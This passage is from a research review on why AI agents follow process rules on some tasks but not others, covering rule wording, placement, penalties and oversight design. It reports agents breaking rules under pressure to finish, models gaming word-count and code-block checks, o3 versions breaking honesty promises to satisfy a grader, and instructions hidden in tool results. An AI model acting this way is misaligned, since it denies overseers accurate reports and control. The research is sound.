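Conditional wording did worse than prescriptive and explanatory wording in the first three agents. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that a conditional rule is easier to overlook because the agent first has to judge whether its action meets the condition. The condition is also redundant here, since a rule about changed functions applies only when the agent changes one.

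The agents' responses to wording had little else in common. Giving a reason made almost no difference to Opus 5's compliance, lowered Sonnet 5's by 22 points and tripled gpt-oss-120b's. The prohibition was by far the worst wording for Sonnet 5, but for Opus 5 it did not reliably differ from any of the others.

In practically every task where Sonnet 5's compliance differed between the prescriptive and prohibitive wordings, it was higher with the prescriptive one, so the result doesn't depend on a few unusual projects. It is less clear why the prohibition was so weak, because Tsuchida and colleagues tested only one sentence per style. "Never … without" is a double negative, and a plainer prohibition might have worked better.

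Qwen3-Coder-Next almost always ignored the rule, so the wording could make little difference. Both open models ran only on the qwen-code harness, so their low compliance could come from the models, the harness or the combination. Harnesses differ in how they insert a configuration file into the prompt.

### Comparing wordings with tasks

In the five-task marker study, compliance differed by 39.3 percentage points between the tasks with the highest and lowest rates. The table compares that spread with the spreads between wordings. The odds ratio is the odds of compliance at the highest rate divided by the odds at the lowest.

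| Study | Model | What varied | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Spread in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McMillan | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Five tasks | 45.1% | 84.4% | 39.3 | 6.6 |
| Tsuchida and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | Four wordings | 64.2% | 78.0% | 13.8 | 2.0 |
| Tsuchida and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | Four wordings | 17.3% | 71.6% | 54.3 | 12 |
| Tsuchida and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | Four wordings | 0.4% | 20.4% | 20.0 | 64 |

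On these figures, wording mattered more than the task for Sonnet 5 and less for Opus 5. For gpt-oss-120b, which mattered more depends on the scale used to compare them, and the odds ratio is very uncertain because the 0.4% probably represents a single compliant session.

The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and programming languages. It may also overstate the effect of wording relative to that of the task, because McMillan's five tasks all involved website code, while Tsuchida and colleagues picked wordings that differed in style.

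The scoring units differ too. McMillan counted functions, while Tsuchida and colleagues counted sessions. Counting by session can magnify a difference. For example, if each session has five functions and omissions are independent, rates of 95% and 85% by function would become 77% and 44% by session.

If McMillan's tasks were scored by session, the short and long ones would differ by about 80 points. That gap is larger than any difference between wordings in the table, but much of it reflects the number of functions.

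The strong claim is therefore not true of models in general, though it may be true of some. Tsuchida and colleagues ran every wording on every task, so their data would allow a better test. They report only averages across tasks, but they have published their materials, so a further analysis could compare the spread across wordings with the spread across tasks, for the same agents and in the same unit.

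### Equivalent wordings of a counting rule

Small changes in phrasing can affect compliance even in a one-sentence request. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models 100 short questions and required an answer of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Each model received every question in every wording three times. The table gives average compliance for 11 models, where N is the required number of words.

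| Wording | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |

The last wording scored 20.5 points below the plain request. Negative phrasing can't be the whole explanation, because the double negative at the top did as well as the plain request. Position also seems to matter. In a follow-up with nine models, "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" scored 18.2 points below the plain request, although it contains no negatives. The sentence is longer and gives the number last.

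Unclear wording alone doesn't explain the effect either. Five people judged whether each wording required exactly N words, and for every wording they saw, at least 90% of their answers were yes. They unanimously agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" required this, yet that wording lowered the models' compliance by 12.2 points.

Wording affects some models much more than others, which the averages don't show. With the worst wording in the table, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 54.7% to 4.7%, while Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 82.3% to 79.0%. But "Use no word count except N" lowered Opus 4.8 from 80.7% to 24.0%, and from first place among the models to fifth. A developer who compares models using a single wording could therefore choose the wrong model.

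The effect also depends on the requirement. An "avoid" wording lowered compliance by only 8.8 points when the rule allowed any length from 8 to 12 words, but by 33.2 points when the rule was to use a keyword exactly once, mostly because models left the keyword out. For a rule about JSON output, the "avoid" wording had the highest average compliance, but this is weak evidence because the reversal comes almost entirely from GPT-4o mini, whose compliance rose from 7% to 55%.

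Changing what the rule required affected compliance more than rephrasing it did. Six models took both length tests, and with the plain wording their average compliance was about 47% on exact counts and 89% on the 8-to-12 range, a difference of 42 points. The worst wording in the table lowered their average on exact counts by 25 points, to about 23%.

Models find it hard to count words exactly however the rule is worded, so some of the failures probably reflect limited ability. The results may not carry over to rules that a model can easily follow, such as a rule to add a comment.

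### Stricter instructions

Someone whose rule keeps failing may want to make it sterner. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-BENCHMARK*, tested this with rules in the system prompt that a user then asked the model to break. Across 32 model configurations and 99 matched scenarios, average compliance was:

- 78.3% when the system prompt simply stated the rule
- 93.2% when it also told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule
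- 85.0% when it also prescribed a particular refusal

To pass with the strictest prompt, a model had to keep the original rule and also give the prescribed refusal, so one that kept the rule but refused in its own words failed. The drop at this step, from 88.6% to 41.1% for DeepSeek V3.1, therefore doesn't mean that the strictest prompt led to more rule-breaking.

The 14.9-point gain from the first version to the second is easier to interpret, but it isn't purely an effect of wording, because the second version also adds instructions for what to do when a user objects.

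Compliance also varied widely between rules. Models obeyed a ban on one particular tool in 89.5% of cases, but a ban on all tools in only 53.2%. That gap is more than twice the gain from stricter wording. However, each rule came with its own user requests, so differences between the requests could explain some of the gap.

Stronger warnings helped some models far more than others. In a separate set of tests, McCauley and colleagues hid instructions in documents and other tool results and measured how often models ignored them. Without a warning, Grok 4.20 and Nova 2 Lite ignored them about equally often (31.0% and 31.6%). A detailed warning in the system prompt raised Grok's rate to 88.9% but Nova's only to 35.2%.

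### Obligations, penalties and pressure

Other information in the prompt can weaken a rule even when the rule's text stays the same. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave twelve models the role of a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required the company to use suppliers with an environmental certificate for purchases over $1,000, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 for the toner the company needed, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. This is a borderline process rule because it restricts how the company buys the toner, and the company gets the toner whether or not the assistant follows the rule.

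When the prompt stated the regulation as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the models chose a certified supplier 100% of the time after rounding, an eleventh did so 96% of the time, and GLM 4.7 Flash 83%. Adding that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400 lowered Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 100% to 34%. With a large fine and a likely audit, its compliance returned to 100%. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres in which fining parents for late pickups led to more late pickups, apparently because parents treated the fine as a price.

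Five models stayed at 100% despite the small fine, and only Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma 4 31B and GLM 4.7 Flash dropped by more than 12 points. Each rate comes from at most 25 runs and has a confidence interval about 20 points wide, so the smaller drops could be due to chance.

The choice of verb mattered too. Compliance fell sharply in Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2 when the regulation was said to "recommend" certified suppliers rather than "expect" them. But this changes the requirement as well as the wording, because people usually treat recommendations as optional. Another version mentioned only that the state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases. Gemini complied with that version 40% of the time, but failing to comply arguably didn't break a rule, because the wording stated no obligation.

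Pressure from people in the company had some of the largest effects. When a manager had given blanket permission to choose any supplier, compliance was 0% in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and penalty level. An urgent deadline lowered compliance even more, and no model complied more than 9% of the time when the rule was the softer version and the fine was small. But in Shin's file-reading experiments, a deadline raised compliance in every model. Whether urgency raises or lowers compliance therefore seems to depend on the rule and the task.

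Adding an instruction to follow all laws regardless of the user's request helped some models much more than others. It raised compliance by 76 points for Grok but only 7 for GLM, averaged over nine kinds of pressure and the two lowest penalty levels. Under deadline pressure, only Qwen 3.5 Flash recovered fully.

Okamoto and colleagues also changed the item the company was buying, and compliance stayed about the same. This is evidence that superficial changes to a task may not affect compliance, but it is weak evidence about different kinds of work, because choosing a supplier is the same job whatever the item.

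### Where the rule reaches the agent

McMillan found no detectable effect from moving a rule within a configuration file. Moving a rule from the user's instructions to a separate document can matter much more. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 97 simulated office scenarios with 12 open models. In one example, company procedure requires two signatures for a payment, but the agent can see in the payment tool that the payment has only one, so it can complete the whole assignment only by breaking the rule.

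In one version the user stated the rule in the assignment, and in the other the rule appeared only in an internal document that the assignment referred to. Lee and colleagues also ran both versions with added pressure to finish, which they call persistence. The prompt told the agent not to stop until the work was done, and the harness sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent broke the rule.

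| Where the rule appeared | Without persistence | With persistence |
|---|---|---|
| User's assignment | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Internal document only | 32.2% | 43.6% |

Without persistence, moving the rule into a document raised violations by 27.5 points. The violation rate rose for all 12 models, but by very different amounts. Gemma 4 31B's rate rose from 1.5% to 66.0%, and five other models' rates rose by at least 45 points. The remaining six models' rates rose by no more than 5.2 points.

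The agents had usually seen the rule before they broke it. In 98.3% of violations in the runs with persistence, the document's rule had appeared on screen before the agent first used a work tool. An AI judge examined 98 of these violations and found that in 87 the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before acting.

However, the two versions differ in more than placement. A user who states the rule also says which items it covers, while an agent that finds the rule in a document has to work that out from the tools. Stating the rule in the assignment also makes clear that the user accepts an incomplete result. Some of the 27.5 points may come from these differences.

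The effect of placement also varied with the kind of task. Without persistence, moving the rule into a document raised violations by 17.0 points in scenarios about sending messages outside the organisation and by 38.1 points in scenarios about deleting data. A tester who studied only one kind of task could therefore badly misjudge the effect of placement.

Persistence changes the assignment rather than the rule, yet it raised the violation rate for the document rules by 11.4 percentage points. In half of the pairs of runs where the agent broke the rule only with persistence, it did so before the harness had sent any reminder, so the opening instruction to finish the job was enough. These rates are probably much higher than in everyday work, because every scenario made the rule an obstacle to finishing.

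### Studies that vary wording and task together

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, gave small Qwen3.5 models three instructions, each in three wordings. They told the models to give a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, the opposite label when classifying a text as positive or negative, and twice the correct answer to arithmetic problems. These instructions concern the result rather than the process, but the design is still useful.

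The three kinds of work can't be compared fairly because each had a different instruction. Within the labelling task, though, each of three wordings appeared with each of three kinds of text. Farajidizaji and Raina report the standard deviation between wordings rather than the compliance rate for each one. With three values, the gap between the highest and lowest must be at least 1.73 times the standard deviation, and the last column shows this minimum. The compliance rates cover only texts that the model labelled correctly under the ordinary instruction.

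| Model | Text | Average compliance | Minimum spread between wordings, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Informal posts | 70.6% | 41 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Film reviews | 63.2% | 52 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Financial news | 67.5% | 47 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Informal posts | 80.0% | 25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Film reviews | 50.1% | 64 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Financial news | 42.7% | 82 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Informal posts | 97.3% | 1 |
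| Qwen3.5-27B | Film reviews | 91.4% | 9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Financial news | 97.6% | 2 |

The 4B model's average compliance differed by only 7 points between kinds of text, but by at least 41 points between wordings of the same instruction. The 9B model's average compliance differed by 37 points between kinds of text, and the difference between wordings was larger than that on two of the three kinds. The 27B model nearly always complied, so both differences were small.

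This is limited evidence against the strong claim for small models. Labelling film reviews and labelling financial news are much more alike than fixing a bug and writing documentation, so more varied tasks could produce larger differences. The published figures also don't show whether the same wording was best for every kind of text.

In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made small changes to 541 prompts from IFEval, a popular test of format rules. They made three new versions of each prompt by rewording it, three by adding an unrelated instruction, and three by changing the requirement or task. For example, they changed a request for a blog post of at least 400 words to one of around 450 words. They then measured how often a model passed the original prompt and all three new versions of a given kind, a score they call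 reliable@4.

| Model | Original prompt | Reworded | Instruction added | Requirement or task changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% |

Rewording lowered the scores less than the other changes did, and Dong and colleagues found the same pattern in most of their 46 models. This fits the strong claim but doesn't establish it, because the last column combines changes to the task with changes to the requirement, and their effects can't be separated. If a prompt had an adjustable requirement, such as a word count, they changed the requirement. Otherwise, they changed the task. Some of the new requirements were also harder to meet, since "around 450 words" leaves less room than "at least 400".

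Neither study shows whether wording or the kind of work matters more, because Farajidizaji and Raina compare wordings on similar tasks, and Dong and colleagues change the task and the rule together.

### Choosing a wording and a place for the rule

A direct command is the safest starting point. "Run the tests before you finish" is better than "If you have changed any code, run the tests" when the agent will always be changing code. When a rule applies only in certain cases, the writer can often keep that limit without an "if" clause, as in "every Python function you add or modify". The requirement should come early in the sentence, and a mandatory rule needs a verb such as "must" rather than "recommends".

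Adding a reason to a rule is worth testing but may backfire, as it did with Sonnet 5. Details of weak enforcement are best left out of the prompt unless the agent needs them for its work.

Someone assigning a task should state the most important rules in the assignment, even if the agent will read them in another document. They should also state that an incomplete result is acceptable if following a rule prevents the agent from finishing. Otherwise, an instruction to keep going until everything is done may lead the agent to break the rule.

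Developers should retest the wording whenever they change the model or harness. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 come from the same company and ran in the same harness, but Opus 5 followed the prohibition in 70.7% of sessions and Sonnet 5 in only 17.3%. A team that shares one configuration file across several agents should compare each wording's lowest compliance rate among those agents and choose the wording for which it is highest, since the average can be good even when one agent ignores the rule.

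Smaller differences between wordings take more sessions to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like Sonnet 5's, between 72% and 17%, a tester needs about a dozen independent sessions per wording. A gap like Opus 5's, between 78% and 64%, takes about 170. A tester can therefore use a small test to catch a wording that fails badly on a new model, but not to choose reliably between two that both work fairly well.

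## Why a model keeps a rule on one task and drops it on another

A model may follow a rule on one task and break it on another, even when the rule's wording and placement stay the same, for four main reasons. The model may already behave as the rule requires on some tasks, the task's demands may compete with the rule, training may have rewarded results more than procedures, or the task may offer a shortcut or more chances to break the rule. Several of these can apply at once.

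### The model would have done it anyway

A ban on extra documentation files is easy to follow when an agent is fixing a typo, because few agents would write documentation for that anyway. An agent building a new feature is more likely to write an explanatory file, so it has to hold back to comply. Compliance would then differ between the two tasks even if the agent ignored the ban on both. If this is the cause, compliance on each task should track how often agents skip the file when there is no ban. On tasks where agents seemed to follow the ban, they should also tend to break a rule that requires a documentation file.

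Huang and colleagues designed a metric for Harness-IF, Against-Prior Accuracy, that counts only rules that go against models' default behaviour. A ban on extra documentation is one of their examples. With invented numbers, the calculation works like this:

1. Nine models do the tasks without the ban, and seven of them write the extra file. The threshold is five out of nine, so the ban counts as going against the default.
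2. The model under test then does the tasks with the ban in place. It writes no extra file on 14 of the 20 occasions when the ban applies.
3. The same model also has to end its work with a short summary, which most models do unprompted. It complies on 19 of 20 occasions.
4. Ordinary accuracy is 33 out of 40, or 82.5%. Against-Prior Accuracy leaves out the summary rule and is 14 out of 20, or 70%.

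The metric removes most, but not all, coincidental compliance. In the example, two of the nine models wrote no extra file even without the ban. If the tested model would also comply 22% of the time without the ban, the ban raised its compliance by about 48 percentage points, not 70.

Against-Prior Accuracy averaged 5.8 points lower than ordinary accuracy. This understates the contrast, because ordinary accuracy includes the rules that go against defaults, which make up 52% of the verdicts. The models must have followed the remaining rules about 12 points more often than those that go against defaults. The difference between the two accuracy measures was nearly as large (5.6 points) for the seven models that Huang and colleagues had not used to label the rules.

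This comparison is correlational. Rules that go against defaults may also be harder to follow, and the study doesn't adjust for that. Each rule also has one label for all tasks, so we can't tell from the data whether the ban goes against the default on new features but not on typo fixes.

Default behaviour doesn't explain McMillan's results. Agents never wrote the required comment unprompted, yet compliance still differed widely between the five tasks.

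### The task and the rule compete

A model has limited room in its output and may also struggle to track several requirements at once. A demanding task could therefore leave less capacity for the rule. If so, compliance should fall as the task becomes more demanding or other rules are added, and adding rules should also make the model worse at the task. The lower compliance on harder mathematics problems fits this explanation.

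Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models short writing tasks with between one and twelve rules, all checked by programs. The average compliance rate for each rule closely followed this formula, where k is the number of rules:

compliance per rule = 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

Each added rule lowered compliance with every rule to about 92% of its previous level. With eight rules, models followed each one about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time.

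Rules compete partly for space in the output. When DeepSeek V4 Pro had more room to write, each added rule lowered compliance to 87.7% of its previous level instead of 73.0%. At those rates, compliance with eight rules would be about 40% of the single-rule level rather than 11%. A low output limit can therefore make a model look unwilling to follow rules on long tasks.

Vasileva also wrote 444 prompts whose rules could not all be kept. The table shows which rules survived in three kinds of direct conflict.

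| Conflict | Rule that usually survived | Rule that usually failed |
|---|---|---|
| Required words contain a banned letter | Include the words: 73–100% | Avoid the letter: 0–7% |
| Digits are both banned and required | Use no digits: 84–91% | Include numbers or equations: 0–4% |
| Sentence lengths must follow two patterns | Alternate short and long: 56% | Make each sentence longer: 7% |

Models follow the requirement more often than the prohibition in one of the first two rows and less often in the other, so they don't seem to favour either type of rule in general. The third row fits the default-behaviour explanation, because ordinary prose already mixes short and long sentences.

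Across all the impossible prompts, models most often followed rules that need only a simple choice. They avoided a banned word 93% of the time, but wrote a sentence that correctly stated its own word count only 3% of the time. This gap partly reflects difficulty, not just priorities, since models managed the self-counting sentence only 22% of the time when it was the only rule. Still, on a demanding task, models may follow a rule that requires one early step more reliably than one that needs attention throughout.

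If keeping one rule used up capacity needed for another, models would tend to break the second when they kept the first. Vasileva found almost no sign of this among 601 pairs of rules. Only one pair had a notable negative correlation, and it was tiny (−0.055). This is evidence against trade-offs between particular rules, but not against a general load that makes every rule a little harder to follow.

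Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, tested competition in the opposite direction by measuring how rules affect performance on the task. They took problems that a model had already solved and turned features of its answer into five rules about length, keywords, style, method and structure. For example, if the answer had three paragraphs, a rule might require three paragraphs. The model's original answer thus showed that it could solve the problem while following the rules.

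With the rules added, models failed many problems they had previously solved. On average across mathematics, multi-step questions and programming, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 91.4% of the problems it had solved without the rules, while the weakest model still solved 64.1%. The losses were often largest in programming, where GLM-Z1-32B still solved 38.2%.

However, not all of this is due to the rules. In mathematics, Qi and colleagues lengthened the original problem without adding any rules, and six models then solved 93–98% of the problems again. With the rules, they solved 87–91%. The rules themselves lowered each model's score by about 3 to 8 points. Some failures were formatting errors, such as a correct answer without its unit.

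The models that failed also gave more weight to the rules' text in their internal calculations while writing. This is only a correlation. The difference was largest towards the end of the answer, so the extra weight could be a result of the failure rather than its cause.

Competition between a task and a rule predicts that a model will do worse on one of them, but not which one. When Qi and colleagues required up to 16 keywords in answers to mathematics problems, models followed the keyword rules over 94% of the time but solved only 84% of the problems they had solved before. An agent that finishes its work but skips the procedure shows the opposite pattern. Competition also does not easily explain McMillan's large differences between tasks, because adding a short comment takes almost no effort.

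### Training rewarded results more than procedures

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Many graders check only the result. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes the extreme case, a test environment in which an automated scorer checks only whether the agent completed the task. Completing the task then earns a reward even when a person would have wanted the agent to stop.

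The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied a similar problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). They asked how an employer should pay someone who has several duties when some are easier to measure than others. Suppose an employee will work eight hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how the time is divided. The employer asks for four hours of checking files, which nobody can observe, and four hours of writing reports, at one report per hour.

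| Pay | Hours checking | Reports written |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 4 | 4 |
| Fixed wage plus £10 per report | 0 | 8 |

With the bonus, every hour of checking costs the employee £10, so the employee stops checking. A bonus of £1 would have the same effect. If an unchecked report is worthless, the employer does best to pay no bonus, even though reports are easy to count. Holmström and Milgrom showed more generally that rewarding a measurable duty can backfire when it competes with an unmeasured one for the employee's time.

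The result reverses if the duties help each other. If half an hour of checking saved an hour of writing, the bonus would encourage checking. If the same holds in AI training, models will keep procedures that help them earn a reward and drop those that only use up time or output. This also fills in the step missing from Shin's first theorem, which is that a model has a reason to skip a procedure that uses up time or output.

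The same procedure could help on one task and hurt on another. Suppose an agent runs the full test suite in half of its training attempts. On small projects, the tests catch mistakes, so the attempts that include them score better. On large projects, the tests take so long that those attempts often time out. Training would then strengthen the testing habit on small projects and weaken it on large ones, even though no grader scored the testing itself.

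*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a toy model in which the reward depended only on the quality of an action. A trait that did not affect the reward still became more common when it was correlated with quality, and less common when the correlation was negative. A trait that never appeared in any attempt could not spread. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds a similar pattern in the training of a real model. Its forecasts of how behaviours would change were more accurate when they combined how common a behaviour was before reinforcement learning with how much it helped earn reward.

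A model can also learn to work out what its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), using saved versions of OpenAI's o3 that came from one reinforcement learning run and had no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented articles and memos. One copy learned that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

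| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The task and the promise were the same within each row, so the difference comes from what the model had learned about the grader and the leadership. The researchers found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style, averaged over 14 sets of tasks. Later versions sided more with the grader, but their preferences among users, leadership and EU law changed little.

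This could make a model behave differently across tasks, because it may think about graders only in some settings. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might try to satisfy the user in ordinary chat but reason about graders on agent tasks that resemble its training. Such a model might follow a process rule where it expects a check and drop it elsewhere. This is a prediction, because they did not test ordinary process rules.

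More varied training may encourage this behaviour. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, with the same total computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. For example, if training is spread evenly over 100 environments, a trick that works in only one earns extra reward in 1% of attempts, while working out what the grader checks can help in all 100. The forum post *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out rare.

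By the same logic, training could favour following procedures if graders checked them in every environment. Yakovleva and colleagues showed that direct training on process rules works. The gains were smaller on unfamiliar rules, which fits the idea that models learn the specific procedures covered in training.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model side with its grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment by Højmark and colleagues on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after this training.

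A reward that doesn't depend on procedure also can't explain why wording matters so much for some models. When Tsuchida and colleagues required comments from Claude Sonnet 5, one wording of the rule worked and another mostly failed. Even if the model's training never rewarded those comments, that was true for both wordings, so it can't explain the difference between them.

### The task offers a shortcut or more chances to slip

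Some tasks offer an easier way to get the result. Shin's file-reading task, for example, included batch tools, and compliance rose sharply when they were removed. If a shortcut like this causes the difference between two tasks, removing it should bring their compliance rates closer together.

A task can also show high compliance because its check is easy to satisfy without doing the work. One of Vasileva's rules required blocks of code, and in 82% of the answers that passed, the blocks were empty. Another rule required seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. On one prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 drafted, counted and revised its sentences but failed because it was off by one word in two places. Llama 3.1 405B passed by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order.

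How often a rule applies also matters, and its effect can easily be mistaken for a weakness with one type of rule. In Harness-IF, the failure rate was 23.8% for rules that required something and 20.8% for rules that prohibited or limited something. Yet 77% of the 8,440 failures involved doing too little, such as omitting a required action, and only 21% involved doing something prohibited or exceeding a limit, largely because the first type of rule had more than three times as many verdicts.

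The number of occasions for following a rule doesn't fully explain why compliance differs between tasks. In McMillan's tasks, compliance was already far lower on the sidebar than on the dashboard in the first three functions. If only the number of occasions mattered, the two tasks would have had the same compliance rate on the first occasion, and a gap would have appeared only in whole-session scores, or later in the session if compliance declines. Shortcuts don't explain everything either, since Shin's privacy task had no batch tool, yet agents rarely masked the personal data first.

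Models also repeat the same failures, which random forgetting doesn't explain. Vasileva gave three models five attempts at each prompt and counted a prompt as a success if any attempt followed every rule. If failures on a prompt were independent, the success rate should have risen by 51 to 54 points at its peak, but it rose by only 22 to 24. Something about the combination of topic and rules made some prompts fail repeatedly.

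### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations differ in how much of their evidence comes from interventions, in which researchers changed the supposed cause and measured the effect.

- **Default behaviour:** Withholding a rule is an intervention that reveals the base rate. The finding that models do worse on rules that go against defaults is correlational, because it compares different rules.
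- **Competition:** Researchers intervened by adding rules, adding work and allowing longer outputs. The evidence about attention and most of the evidence about problem difficulty are correlational.
- **Training:** Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders, and Yakovleva and colleagues changed the training itself. The claim that result-only grading causes agents to skip ordinary process rules is still an inference.
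- **Shortcuts and occasions:** Removing the batch tools was an intervention. The decline within sessions is observational, because later functions also differ from earlier ones in other ways.

An intervention can raise compliance without explaining why two tasks differ. Suppose an agent follows a rule 90% of the time on task A and 50% on task B. If removing a shortcut from both tasks raises these rates to 92% and 88%, the gap shrinks from 40 points to 4, so the shortcut explains most of the original gap. If the rates rise to 98% and 58% instead, removing the shortcut helped on both tasks but left the gap unchanged. The tests in the table should therefore be run on both tasks.

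Measuring the base rate first makes sense because it only requires deleting the rule. The tester should also check the output limit early, because a response that gets cut off can look like several of the other patterns.

| Observation | Explanation it favours | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance is high on one task even without the rule | Default behaviour | Ask for the opposite behaviour on both tasks and see whether the model follows |
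| Compliance falls when the prompt adds other rules or more work | Competition | Raise the output limit, then split the work into separate requests |
| The model keeps the rule but gets worse results | Competition, with the task giving way | Compare with a prompt of the same length that has no rule |
| Compliance is higher on tasks where the prompt suggests that someone will check the procedure | Training | Keep the rule the same and state either that a grader checks the procedure or that it checks only the result |
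| The agent gets the result with a faster tool or skips a slow step | Shortcut | Remove the tool, or make the required step equally fast |
| The model passes the check with an empty or copied step | Shortcut that satisfies the check | Require evidence that only the real step could produce |
| Compliance is equal on the first occasion but lower over the whole session | More occasions to slip | Shorten the longer task, or repeat the rule halfway through |
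| Compliance differs from the first occasion, with equal base rates and no shortcut | Competition or training, or a cause outside these four | Change one feature of the task at a time, such as new code versus existing code |

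## Choosing oversight when compliance differs between tasks

Differences in compliance between tasks matter most when people rely on an agent to help with its own oversight. Four common oversight steps are themselves process rules:

| What the agent should do | What happens if it doesn't | What software could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before an irreversible act, such as deleting data | Nobody gets the chance to refuse | Hold the act until a person approves it |
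| Show its work for review | The reviewer sees only the result | Reject a submission that lacks the required material |
| Run a check, such as a test suite | Faults go unnoticed | Run the check automatically |
| Log the reason for each decision | An investigator has to guess the reasons | Require a reason with every action, although it may not be the real one |

A missing request for approval is especially hard to notice, because the approver sees the same thing whether the agent failed to ask when it should have or had nothing to ask about.

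### Errors from assuming equal compliance

An average compliance rate applies only to the mix of tasks behind it. McMillan's five coding tasks average 71.2% if each supplies an equal share of the functions. If 70% of the functions come from refactoring and 7.5% from each of the other tasks, the average is:

0.70 × 45.1% + 0.075 × (82.6% + 84.4% + 72.7% + 71.3%) = 54.9%

In 1,000 functions, the agent would leave out the comment about 450 times instead of 290. A team that moves from building a product to maintaining it could therefore see compliance fall even with the same agent and the same rule. If the team keeps a separate compliance rate for each kind of task, it can recalculate the average as its work changes.

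Combining two checks is less safe than their overall skip rates suggest if the agent skips both on the same tasks. Suppose an agent should run the tests and ask a person to review the change, and it skips each step in 10% of sessions. If the omissions are independent, it skips both in 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of sessions. But if all the omissions fall in a fifth of the tasks, the agent skips each step 50% of the time on those tasks. Even if the omissions are independent within those tasks, it skips both steps in 25% of them, or 5% of all sessions. With a third step that follows the same pattern, it would skip all three in 2.5% of sessions, compared with 0.1% if all omissions were independent.

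More generally, if two steps have equal skip rates within each task, the chance of missing both is the square of the average skip rate plus the variance of that rate between tasks. In the example, this is 0.01 + 0.04. The increase is smaller when tasks differ less. If two steps each had the skip rates from McMillan's five tasks, the agent would miss both 10.3% of the time, compared with 8.3% if every task had the average rate.

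A clean test record can also mislead. If an agent breaks no rules in 300 independent sessions, its violation rate is probably below about 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce 300 clean sessions only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But that limit applies only to sessions like those tested. If all 300 sessions were easy and a fifth of the real work is harder, the overall violation rate could be as high as 21%, because the agent might break rules in up to 1% of the easy sessions and all of the hard ones.

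### Testing the worst tasks and auditing by type

The simplest improvement is to run more of the test sessions on tasks where the agent is likely to break the rule. A small test that tries every wording on every task can help find them. Tasks that offer a shortcut, run for a long time or call for something the model doesn't do by default are good candidates.

In a small test, one task may score lowest just by chance. If an agent's true compliance is 80% on each of ten tasks and each task gets ten sessions, the lowest score will typically be about 60%. The tester should therefore run new sessions on the lowest-scoring tasks before relying on the result. Sixty sessions without a violation on one kind of task suggest a violation rate below about 5%, and 300 suggest a rate below 1%. At $2 a session, the longer test would cost $600 for each kind of task, and the team would need to repeat it after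 changing the model or harness.

Testing can't cover every task that will come up, so the next step is to audit real sessions, with more audits for riskier kinds of work. Suppose that each month an agent handles 900 routine updates, breaking a rule in 1% of them, and 100 database migrations, breaking it in 30%. The reviewers have time for 100 audits.

| Audits of routine updates | Audits of migrations | Violations found on average |
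|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 80 | 24.2 |

Both plans take the same amount of work, but reviewers find six times as many violations with the second. To estimate the overall violation rate, they must weight the rate for each kind of work by its share of the total. This gives 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%, compared with 24.2% in the audited sample. They should also keep auditing some routine updates, or they won't notice if compliance there gets worse.

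At 20 minutes each, 100 audits a month take about 33 hours. Audits also find violations only after they happen, which is too late if the agent has deleted something without asking.

### Reading logs instead of reports

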